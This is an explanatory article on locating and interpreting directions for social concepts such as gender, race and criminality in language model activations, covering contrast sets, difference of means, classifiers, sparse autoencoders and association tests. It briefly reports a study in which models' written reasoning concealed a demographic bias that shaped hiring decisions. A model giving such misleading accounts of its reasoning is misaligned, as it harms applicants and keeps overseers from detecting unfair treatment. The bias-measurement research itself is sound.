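# Finding and interpreting directions for social concepts in language model activations

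## What a direction in a language model is

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, then uses them to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. With social concepts, they want to know what a model represents when it processes the word "criminal", or a first name that suggests a race, and whether they can find out without relying on the model's output. They usually look for a *direction*, which is a fixed way of weighting and adding up the numbers so that the total rises as the concept becomes more prominent in the text.

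A model's own account of its reasoning is a poor guide to what influences its output. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a study of models in hiring, found that models could infer an applicant's demographics from something as slight as a college affiliation and become biased as a result, while their written step-by-step reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Reading the activations directly avoids that problem, but someone still has to interpret them. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) placed terms on an axis running from good to bad meanings, and "Criminal" was the most negative term in all six models. That result might be part of a prejudice about some group of people, or it might just reflect what the word means.

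### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). An *activation* is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token has a vector, called the *residual stream*, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Within each layer, attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector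 into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Attention adds information from the context to each token's vector. In "the lawyer defended the criminal", the vector at "criminal" can contain information about the lawyer after a few layers.

Activation vectors can contain thousands of numbers. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) studies two of Meta's Llama models, one with 3,072 numbers per activation and the other with 8,192. There is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 1,407th number, to stand for gender. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions that combine many coordinates.

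### Projection and cosine similarity

Write **a** for an activation and **d** for a direction of length one. The *projection* of **a** on **d** is their dot product:

**a · d** = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of 3,072. If the activation is **a** = (3, 4) and the direction is **d** = (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, so the activation lies 4.8 units along the direction.

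*Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, leaving only the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a · b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The length of (3, 4) is 5 and the length of **d** is 1, so their cosine similarity is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction).

Projection and cosine similarity can rank activations differently. The activation (10, 0) has a projection of 8 on **d** but a cosine of only 0.8, so it lies further along **d** than (3, 4) does but is less closely aligned with it. Kozlowski and Boutyline use projection to place words on an axis such as beautiful–ugly, and cosine similarity to compare one axis with another.

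Both formulas also assume a geometry, and training does not determine which geometry is right. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues this for the output end of the model. The model scores a candidate next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with a stored vector for that word. Doubling the first entry of every stored word vector and halving the first entry of every final activation leaves all the scores and predictions unchanged, but it can change the angles between directions. Two differences between word vectors that were (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Two concepts that looked unrelated now look fairly similar. The paper proposes a replacement for the ordinary dot product, estimated from the spread of the stored word vectors, so that concepts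 that can vary independently are at right angles.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a fixed notion of angle does not describe the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head draws from, since one can distort those vectors freely without changing the model's behaviour. That distortion does not affect the residual stream, and the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe preserves every dot product. An ordinary cosine is therefore better justified in the residual stream than inside an attention head, although a value like 0.2 still means very little without something to compare it with.

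### From word vectors to activations

The method is older than today's models. Before 2020, language software often relied on word embeddings, which are fixed tables with one vector per word, learned from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a table built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word, and subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". When they projected occupation words onto the result, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most female, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most male. The ordering agreed moderately well with how stereotyped American crowd workers judged the occupations to be (a rank correlation of 0.51). However, a single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a direction. "Man" is also a verb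 and an exclamation, and Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their place in a pack of cards as well as in gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. They called it the gender direction and then removed it from words that should be gender-neutral.

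Zero on an axis like the gender direction is not necessarily the neutral point. In their results, the word "male" fell on the female side, though less far out than "female". They could only speculate about why, with phrases like "male nurse" as one possible cause.

A current model gives a word a different activation in each context and at each layer, so "criminal" has no single vector. In a model with 28 layers, the phrases "criminal lawyer", "criminal record" and "the criminal fled" already give the word 84 activations. The researcher has to choose which prompt, token and layer to use. Kozlowski and Boutyline put every word into four stock prompts (such as "Tell me about …"), averaged the activations over all tokens and all four prompts, and used layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 40 of the larger. This roughly recreates the old table of one vector per word. The resulting vectors are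 easy to compare with human ratings of words, but they discard the context that distinguishes these models from a table.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mathematical results explaining why concepts should form directions apply to the last layer, while experiments keep finding the cleanest directions in the middle layers. Why this happens remains an open problem.

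### The linear representation hypothesis

This work is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that models represent concepts as directions. The hypothesis does not hold for every concept, since some language models lay out the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Limiting it to "some concepts" makes it nearly impossible to refute, because defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is testable only when one specifies the concept, model, location in the model and set of texts.

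An example in their survey shows how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a label from activations) on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. The model had a direction for a slightly different concept from the one the researchers first tested. Race and criminality leave far more room for this kind of mismatch than a board game does.

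The hypothesis also bundles together claims that can come apart. Park and colleagues distinguish three. One is that pairs such as queen–king and woman–man all differ along the same line. The other two matter more for what follows:

- **Reading.** A linear function of the activation, **w · a** + b, predicts whether the concept is present.
- **Moving.** Adding a multiple of a direction to the activation, **a** + c**d**, changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

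Being able to read a concept from a direction does not guarantee that moving the activation along that direction will change the model's output. A successful reading shows how the text shaped the activation, but the effect of moving it depends on how later layers turn the activation into an output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y, which both equal 1 when the text is about a woman and −1 when it is about a man, and no later layer uses y. A probe on y will be right every time, but changing y will not affect the output.

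The same thing happens in real models, though they are messier. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes one way it can happen. In a finite sample, even a direction that the network never uses will correlate slightly with the label by chance, and a probe with no penalty on large weights can exploit that correlation. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions to which later layers respond strongly. The probes still detected the concept about as well as before, and adding their directions to the activations changed the output much more effectively. A probe can also pick up a different concept that correlates with the intended one in the training data. In Park and colleagues' example, if French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly detect French.

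There is also a mathematical reason not to treat a difference between two activations as interchangeable with the weights of a probe, even though both are lists of 3,072 numbers. Yao and colleagues show that they are different kinds of object. If you double the first coordinate of every activation, the first entry of the difference also doubles, but the probe's first weight must halve to keep its output the same.

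*It's How You Ask* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model encoding a social concept without that concept affecting its output. The study used 1,034 prompts, each written in a style associated with men and in one associated with women, and signed with gendered names. Probes could read both the gender of the name and the style of writing from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but only the style affected what the model wrote. The probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

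Activations can also influence a model's output when probes recover little from them, at least in vision models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images and found that swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Four things that "bias" can mean

A language model can *represent a social category*, meaning that its activations differ between text about women and text about men, or between names common in different ethnic groups. This is not harmful in itself, and a model that couldn't do it would often get pronouns wrong. But the label given to a direction is weak evidence of what the direction represents. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity and listed the tokens most strongly associated with each probe's direction.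 In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the "Asian" probe produced "Asian", "Chinese", "Yuan" and "Hong", along with a few unrelated tokens. The "Black" probe produced mostly code fragments and unrelated words.

A model can also *represent an attribute*, such as criminality or competence. The very negative position of "Criminal" in *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* is an example. That position alone doesn't show how the model represents any group of people.

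Stereotypes involve a model *associating a category with an attribute*. Bolukbasi and colleagues count the unequal distances from "nurse" to "woman" and to "man" as evidence of bias. Closeness to "woman" alone is not evidence, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", as both are people. An association still needs interpreting, because the geometry in their data barely separates definition from stereotype. Checking whether a word lay closer to "she" or "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 89% of words gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing". Crowd workers supplied the distinction between the two groups. Published work can also blur the distinction by using "gender" sometimes for a category and sometimes for an association. Lee and colleagues point out that Park's group studied it as the step from "king" to "queen", while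 Templeton and colleagues, examining Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, studied it through sentences like "I asked the nurse a question, and …".

Finally, a model can *treat people differently* in its outputs. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) measures this without examining the model's internals. It changed only the names in 211 short biographies and compared how often models answered "yes" to questions about the person when the name was typical of a minority group and when it was typical of White people. A gap is direct evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show the cause. The name might have changed the answer because the model associated it with crime, inferred class or nationality from it, or had rarely seen it in training.

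## How a direction for a social concept is computed

Researchers usually compute a direction from a *contrast set*, which is two groups of texts that differ in the concept, such as sentences about women and sentences about men. They run both groups through the model and record one activation per text at a chosen layer and token. They then reduce the two groups of activations to a single vector and scale it to length one. The choice of texts, layer, token, and reduction method can each change the result, so two papers can use the name "criminality direction" for vectors that have little in common.

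### Choosing the contrast set

The simplest method subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other. The resulting direction includes every average difference between the groups, whether or not the researcher intended to capture it. Anything that varies within the groups but has the same average in both cancels out.

Word lists are the quickest contrast set to write, and studies of criminality have used them. A direction computed from "thief, burglar, fraudster" and "honest, lawful, upright" captures every difference between the two lists, including grammar, since the first list is nouns and the second is adjectives. Antonym pairs, which Kozlowski and Boutyline use for axes like beautiful–ugly, control for more, because the two words usually share a part of speech and a topic. But one word is often nicer than the other, so the direction tends to include *valence*,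 which is how good or bad a word's meaning is.

When two prompts differ only in a name, the difference between their activations reflects everything the model associates with the names, not only race. Averaging over many names cancels what is specific to each name but keeps what a group's names have in common. If one group's names split into more tokens, the direction will partly reflect token count.

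Pairs can also contrast a stereotyped statement with an anti-stereotyped one. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) builds such pairs from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, the police have stopped a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider for speeding and running a red light, and the model has to say who was driving. The text gives no way to know, so the right answer is "Can't answer". Both examples in a pair repeat the same question and differ only in the answer letter, and the positive example has the less stereotyped answer. The paper uses 300 pairs for each of eight topics, including race, gender and age.

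Both prompts in a pair contain both names, so race largely cancels out. The remaining difference is between giving a stereotyped answer and avoiding one, and part of that may just be the difference between guessing and declining to guess. This suits the study's purpose of reducing biased answers, but the resulting "race" vector is not a direction for race, so projecting names onto it would not show which race the model infers from them.

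The choice of opposite matters as much as the choice of concept. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation consists of three numbers: how much the text concerns the law, how far it involves breaking the law rather than obeying it, and how unpleasant it is. Let the averages be (1, 1, 1) for criminal words, (1, −1, −1) for law-abiding words, (0, 0, 0) for neutral words like "table", (0, 0, 1) for bad words like "awful" and (0, 0, −1) for good words. Subtracting the averages gives three directions:

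- criminal minus law-abiding: (0, 2, 2)
- criminal minus neutral: (1, 1, 1)
- bad minus good: (0, 0, 2)

The cosine between the first two is 0.82. The bad–good direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the first and 0.58 with the second. All three are similar enough that someone could mistake them for versions of the same concept, but they place words quite differently. Here are the projections of three expressions, after scaling each direction to length one:

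| Expression | Its activation | Criminal minus law-abiding | Criminal minus neutral | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "courtroom" | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| "earthquake" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1 |
| "charming thief" | (1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.58 | −1 |

On the criminal–law-abiding direction, an earthquake scores as more criminal than a charming thief. On the criminal–neutral direction, all three expressions score the same, but for different reasons. The same problem can produce a false finding about stereotypes. If a model associated a group's names with unpleasant things in general, those names would lie towards the "criminal" end of the criminal–law-abiding direction even if the model didn't associate the group with crime in particular.

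A better-matched contrast set can fix this. Subtracting equally unpleasant words that have nothing to do with the law gives (1, 1, 0), which removes valence but keeps the legal topic. Subtracting unpleasant legal words that don't involve breaking the law, such as "lawsuit", gives (0, 1, 0). Researchers can't read these three numbers off a real model, so they have to match the sets by using human ratings of the words or by choosing sentences carefully.

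The format of the prompt can change the direction even when the concept and the questions stay the same. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed directions in Llama 2-7B-Chat from 36 sets of two-choice questions about how an AI assistant behaves, using seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five examples. Directions computed from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling variation can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of 200 or more examples of one prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99.

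The seven types of vector were about equally effective at changing the model's answers when added to its activations. Several nearly perpendicular directions can therefore shift the same behaviour, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* direction for it.

### Recording the activations

A direction is specific to the layer it was computed at. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed a direction at every layer of 29 models for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility. For each concept, Henry found the stretch of layers around the point where the two groups were furthest apart relative to their spread, and compared the directions at the start and end of that stretch. Their average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it to about 0.970. Projecting activations from a later layer onto a direction from an early layer may therefore reveal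 little about the concept.

Henry points out that the layer where the two groups separate best may just be the layer where the texts differ most in surface form. Directions from just beyond the stretch did better than directions from the point of best separation in 341 of 493 cases. This was an effect of depth, because they beat directions from other layers at a similar depth in only 263 cases, which is no better than chance.

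Siddique and colleagues used two tests to choose layers in Mistral 7B Instruct. A classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups rose sharply between layers 7 and 13. When they added the vector at each layer in turn, accuracy on held-out questions rose at about the same depth, so they used layers 13 and 14.

The choice of token matters because, in most language models, the activation at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that clarify its meaning come later. For the same reason, someone who wants "criminal lawyer" to count as a profession should record the activation at "lawyer" or after it.

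Researchers often compute a direction from the activation at the last token of the text, or from the average activation over all its tokens. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared the two methods by splitting its topics into halves twenty times and checking whether the halves gave similar directions. For the smaller of its two models, the agreement in English was 0.858 with the last token and 0.724 with the average, while in Hausa it was 0.708 and 0.399. In Yoruba the halves barely agreed even with the last token (0.105), so a method that gives a stable direction in one language can fail in another.

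Computing a direction takes a fairly modest number of texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared directions from small samples with a direction from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 question sets, the cosine similarity between the two passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The small samples came from the same 500 pairs, so these figures slightly overstate the agreement expected with fresh data.

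Some contrast sets compare a fixed group of concept examples with random texts. For these, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the difference of means falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random texts, so using four times as many halves the typical error. Adding random texts doesn't correct a badly chosen group of concept examples, and a direction that mixes crime with unpleasantness will be just as stable as one that doesn't.

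### Difference of means

Write **a**⁺ for activations from the first group and **a**⁻ for activations from the second. The *difference of means* is

**d** = mean(**a**⁺) − mean(**a**⁻)

If the texts come in pairs, the difference between the two groups' average activations equals the average of the differences within the pairs, so changing how the texts are paired doesn't change the direction.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that this vector is the best single shift from one group to the other. Suppose you add the same vector **v** to every activation in the second group and want each one to land as close as possible to its partner in the first. Write **δ** for the difference between a pair and **μ** for the average difference. Then

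mean ‖**δ** − **v**‖² = mean ‖**δ** − **μ**‖² + ‖**μ** − **v**‖²

Only the last term depends on **v**, and it is zero when **v** = **μ**. The result is about the average squared error, so the shift can still be poor for individual texts. The proof also holds for any two groups of texts, so it doesn't show that the shift corresponds to the intended concept.

Pairs with large differences count for more in a plain average. To correct for this, Nguyen and Leng scale each difference to length one before adding them up. If three pairs have differences (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the first pair makes the plain average point almost entirely along the first coordinate. Scaling first gives (1, 2), which points more along the second coordinate, on which two of the three pairs agree. Whether scaling is better depends on whether the large difference was an accident or came from a particularly clear example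 of the concept.

### The first principal component

The *first principal component* of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Siddique and colleagues computed it for the pair differences **δ** by choosing the length-one vector **w** that maximizes the sum of (**δ** · **w**)². The reasoning is that each difference contains the concept plus some irrelevant material, and because all the pairs share the concept, it should account for most of that sum.

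Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average from the data, as does the version in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026). When the data are pair differences, that average is the difference of means, so subtracting it removes what all the pairs share. For example, if two pairs have differences (4, 2) and (4, −2), their average is (4, 0). Without subtracting it, the first principal component is (1, 0), the same direction as the difference of means. After subtracting it, only (0, 2) and (0, −2) are left, and the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the difference of means. Im and Li describe the extreme case, in which every pair has exactly the same difference. The pairs then agree completely on the direction, but subtracting the average leaves no variation, so the first principal component is undefined.

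*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that avoids the problem. This version subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations, so each pair contributes **δ**/2 and −**δ**/2. These average to zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing.

A principal component also has an arbitrary sign, because a line of greatest variation can point either way. *EasySteer* projects both groups onto the component and flips its sign if the positive group has the lower average projection. Without a step like this, the positive end could mean "more criminal" in one layer and "less criminal" in the next.

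### The weights of a classifier

The third method trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the direction. *Logistic regression* estimates the probability that an activation belongs to the first group as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w · a** + b))

and adjusts **w** and b until the correct labels are as probable as possible. The vector **w** is the direction.

This method became well known through work on image classifiers, for which Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). They trained a linear classifier to separate a model's activations for pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random pictures, and took the vector at right angles to the boundary between them. They could then measure how much a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the model's score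 for "zebra". Because the classifier compared the concept with random pictures rather than with its opposite, these vectors resemble "criminal minus neutral" more than "criminal minus law-abiding".

*Linear discriminant analysis* is a related classifier with an explicit formula, which Braun gives as

**w** ∝ **Σ**⁻¹ (mean(**a**⁺) − mean(**a**⁻))

Here **Σ** describes how activations vary and co-vary within the groups. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's within-group variance, so coordinates that vary less get more weight. If the spread is the same in every direction, the result points the same way as the difference of means.

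An activation has thousands of coordinates, while a contrast set has perhaps a few hundred texts, so many different weight vectors will separate the groups perfectly. Training's penalty on large weights helps determine which one the classifier learns. This may be why classifier directions are less repeatable than differences of means. In the split-half test on English last-token activations, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* found an agreement of 0.516 for classifier weights and 0.858 for the difference of means in one model, and 0.676 and 0.877 in a larger one. The study used one fixed penalty and didn't choose layers to suit the classifier, so better settings might narrow the gap.

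### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The activations for criminal words average (4, 2), and those for law-abiding words average (0, 0). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently.

The difference of means is (4, 2). Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives the classifier direction (4/4, 2/0.25) = (1, 8). The cosine between them is

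(4 × 1 + 2 × 8) / (√20 × √65) = 20 / 36.06 ≈ 0.55

Both come from the same words and the same activations, and yet they are about 56 degrees apart.

Now take a word at (4, 0). The point halfway between the two groups is (2, 1). With both directions scaled to length one, the projections are:

| | Difference of means | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The word (4, 0) | 3.58 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.24 |

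The word lies well past the midpoint on the criminal side along the difference of means, but on the law-abiding side along the classifier direction.

The right answer depends on what the two numbers stand for. If the first is unpleasantness and the second is breaking the law, the word is something like "earthquake", and the classifier gets it right. But the second number could instead stand for an accident of the word lists, such as a grammatical ending that nearly all the criminal words share. The classifier would give that ending most of the weight because it is so consistent.

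The classifier separates the original groups better than the difference of means does. The two group averages are 4.5 standard deviations apart along the classifier's direction, compared with 2.5 along the difference of means. If the words in each group follow a bell curve around their average, a cut-off at the midpoint would sort about 99% of words correctly with the classifier and 89% with the difference of means.

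The ranking of the two directions reverses when they are used to move activations. Adding the difference between the averages, (4, 2), to the law-abiding average gives exactly the criminal average. Moving the same distance along the classifier direction gives about (0.55, 4.44), whose second number is nearly five standard deviations beyond the criminal average. Such an activation would rarely, if ever, occur in the model normally, so the model's response to it may have little to do with criminality.

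### More than two groups, and scaling

Race has more than two groups, and a direction from White to Black names doesn't determine where Asian or Hispanic names should lie. The averages of k groups can differ along up to k − 1 dimensions, so four groups may need three directions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) applies principal component analysis to the group averages and keeps the whole space that the components span. Another approach is to train a classifier with a separate weight vector for each group.

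The last step is to divide the direction by its length. This makes projections on different directions easier to compare, but it discards how far apart the groups were. If you split one list of words into two random halves and subtract their averages, you get a short vector that reflects only noise. After scaling, it has length one, like a direction for gender. The original distance between the groups is therefore worth reporting, along with their spread.

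### Directions from a sparse autoencoder

All the methods so far begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a large collection of candidate directions without being given any concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the language model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen give its two steps as

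**z** = σ(**a** W_enc + **b**_enc)

**â** = **z** W_dec + **b**_dec

The first step turns an activation **a** into a long list **z**, whose entries are called *latents*. The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The second step uses the remaining entries to rebuild the activation as **â**. Training makes **â** as close as possible to **a** while penalising the number of non-zero latents. In the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used, about ten of roughly 131,000 latents were non-zero at a time.

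Each latent has a column of W_enc, which detects when the latent should be active, and a row of W_dec, which the latent adds to the rebuilt activation. Researchers usually use the row as the direction. The column works like a classifier's weights and can contain terms that help detect the concept but aren't part of it, as in the (1, 8) direction above.

The researcher still has to find the right latent among thousands, and can use automatic labels to do so. Another language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short description of it. The researcher can search these descriptions for words such as "crime" or "gender". Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) warn in *AxBench* that the descriptions often concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts. For example, a latent labelled "crime" might be active only on the word itself.

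The other option is to pick the latent that best predicts human labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts that users had tagged by topic on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They predicted that a post had a given tag when the share of its tokens on which a latent was active passed a threshold, then scored how well these predictions matched the real tags. *MAxBench* (2026) uses the correlation between a latent and a label, and keeps several of the best latents instead of one.

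Choosing a latent this way makes the result depend on the contrast set again, because the labelled texts determine which latent is called "criminality", even though they no longer determine the directions themselves. If all the crime texts are unpleasant and the others aren't, the chosen latent could be one for unpleasantness. The dictionary may also have no latent for the concept, since it isn't guaranteed to be complete.

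### How the methods compare

*AxBench* tested these methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. The detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher projection than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. To measure steering, researchers add the direction to the model's activations and have another language model rate the resulting text. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines ratings of whether the text includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

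| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component, randomly paired texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component, concept texts only | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The classifier and the difference of means are equally good at detection, but the difference of means scores more than twice as high on steering, which fits the worked example. All the steering scores are low, whereas prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894.

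A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the language model's activations, scored 0.914 on detection. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the best directions' performance. A direction for a social concept could likewise score well on such a test by detecting words such as "police" and "prison".

The autoencoder results depend heavily on how one picks the latent. Using labelled texts instead of automatic labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the shortfall came from the labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to Stack Exchange tags, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the fifty best matches between latents and tags.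 Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting scored higher on them too.

Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours of an AI assistant, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They added each direction to the activations at layer 13 and measured the probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. This probability averaged 71% with the difference of means, 56% with a classifier and 53% with the first principal component of pair differences. The difference of means gave the highest probability for every behaviour. When they plotted the activations for one behaviour, the two groups differed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, as in the example with (4, 2) and (4, −2).

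Siddique and colleagues, however, say that the difference of means could replace their principal component "to a similar effect". The two claims are compatible if the centring step is the cause, since Siddique and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average. *AxBench* and the paper by Im and Li mostly cover topics and assistant behaviours. Their rankings are a reason to try the difference of means first for a social category, but they don't show that it will give the best direction.

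Sometimes the pairs don't share a direction, so no method finds a good one. Braun and colleagues computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Where these cosines were high, adding the average to the activations changed the model's answers more strongly and more reliably. Across all 36 question sets, about a third of the answers moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual sets. In the sets where this worked worst, the pair differences pointed in widely varying directions, and some were at right angles to their average.

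## Measuring words and groups against the direction

To test whether a model associates a group with crime, researchers project names from that group and a comparison group onto a criminality direction. If one group's names project further towards "criminal" than the other's, by more than the choice of names could explain, that is evidence of an association. A single name's projection can't show this because zero isn't necessarily neutral and the scale changes from layer to layer.

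### Comparing groups of names

Suppose a researcher has twenty names typical of Black Americans and twenty typical of White Americans. The researcher puts every name into the same fifty sentences, projects the activations onto the direction, and averages the fifty projections for each name. The estimate is the difference between the mean of these averages for the Black names and the mean for the White names.

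That gap doesn't show which group is unusual. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.0, the model might associate Black names with crime, or White names with respectability. Measuring names from several other groups can help distinguish these explanations.

A comparison is also necessary because a text can be strongly negative without being biased. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) makes this point about valence. It projects the vector for a neutral attribute onto a pleasant–unpleasant direction and measures how far the projection moves when the social group in the text changes.

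Using fifty sentences per name can make the gap look more certain than it is, because each group has 1,000 projections but only twenty names. Suppose names within a group differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each sentence adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. Treating all 1,000 projections as independent gives a standard error of √(1.25/1000) ≈ 0.035 for a group's average. But another twenty names would give a different average, and the standard error that accounts for this is √(0.25/20 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.116, more than three times as large.

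One way to estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the groups is to resample whole names. The researcher draws twenty names from each group with replacement, recomputes the gap, repeats this a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To include the uncertainty in the direction, the researcher also resamples the texts used to find it.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

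Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind, the Word Embedding Association Test, for fixed word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Their version replaces reaction times with cosine similarities.

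The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as names from two groups, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word **w** gets an association score:

s(**w**) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over A − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over B

If every vector has length one, a cosine equals a dot product, so s(**w**) is the dot product of **w** with a single vector, the average of A minus the average of B. The test therefore projects words onto a difference-of-means direction that hasn't been scaled to length one.

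The effect size compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

For example, suppose three names in X score 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, and three in Y score 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00. The averages differ by 0.06, the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.034, and the effect size is about 1.76. The p-value is the fraction of all possible divisions of the six names into two groups of three that give a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 20 divisions, and only the real one gives a gap of 0.06, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. With three names per group, the p-value can't be lower than 0.05, however strong the association.

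The effect size doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap, so dividing all six scores by 100 would leave it at 1.76. It reaches its maximum of 2 whenever all the names within each group have the same score, even if the two groups' scores differ only slightly. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size also doesn't guarantee a low p-value.

A 2016 draft of *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan) reports results for GloVe word vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41 and a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

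The race result doesn't show whether there is a link with crime beyond a general negative association. The list of unpleasant words included "murder", "assault" and "jail", but also "vomit", "cancer" and "divorce". Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran another test with names from a study of hiring discrimination, once with a long list like this and once with a short list of words such as "awful", "nasty" and "failure", none of which is about crime. The effect size was 1.50 with the long list and 1.28 with the short one, so the association doesn't depend on the crime words.

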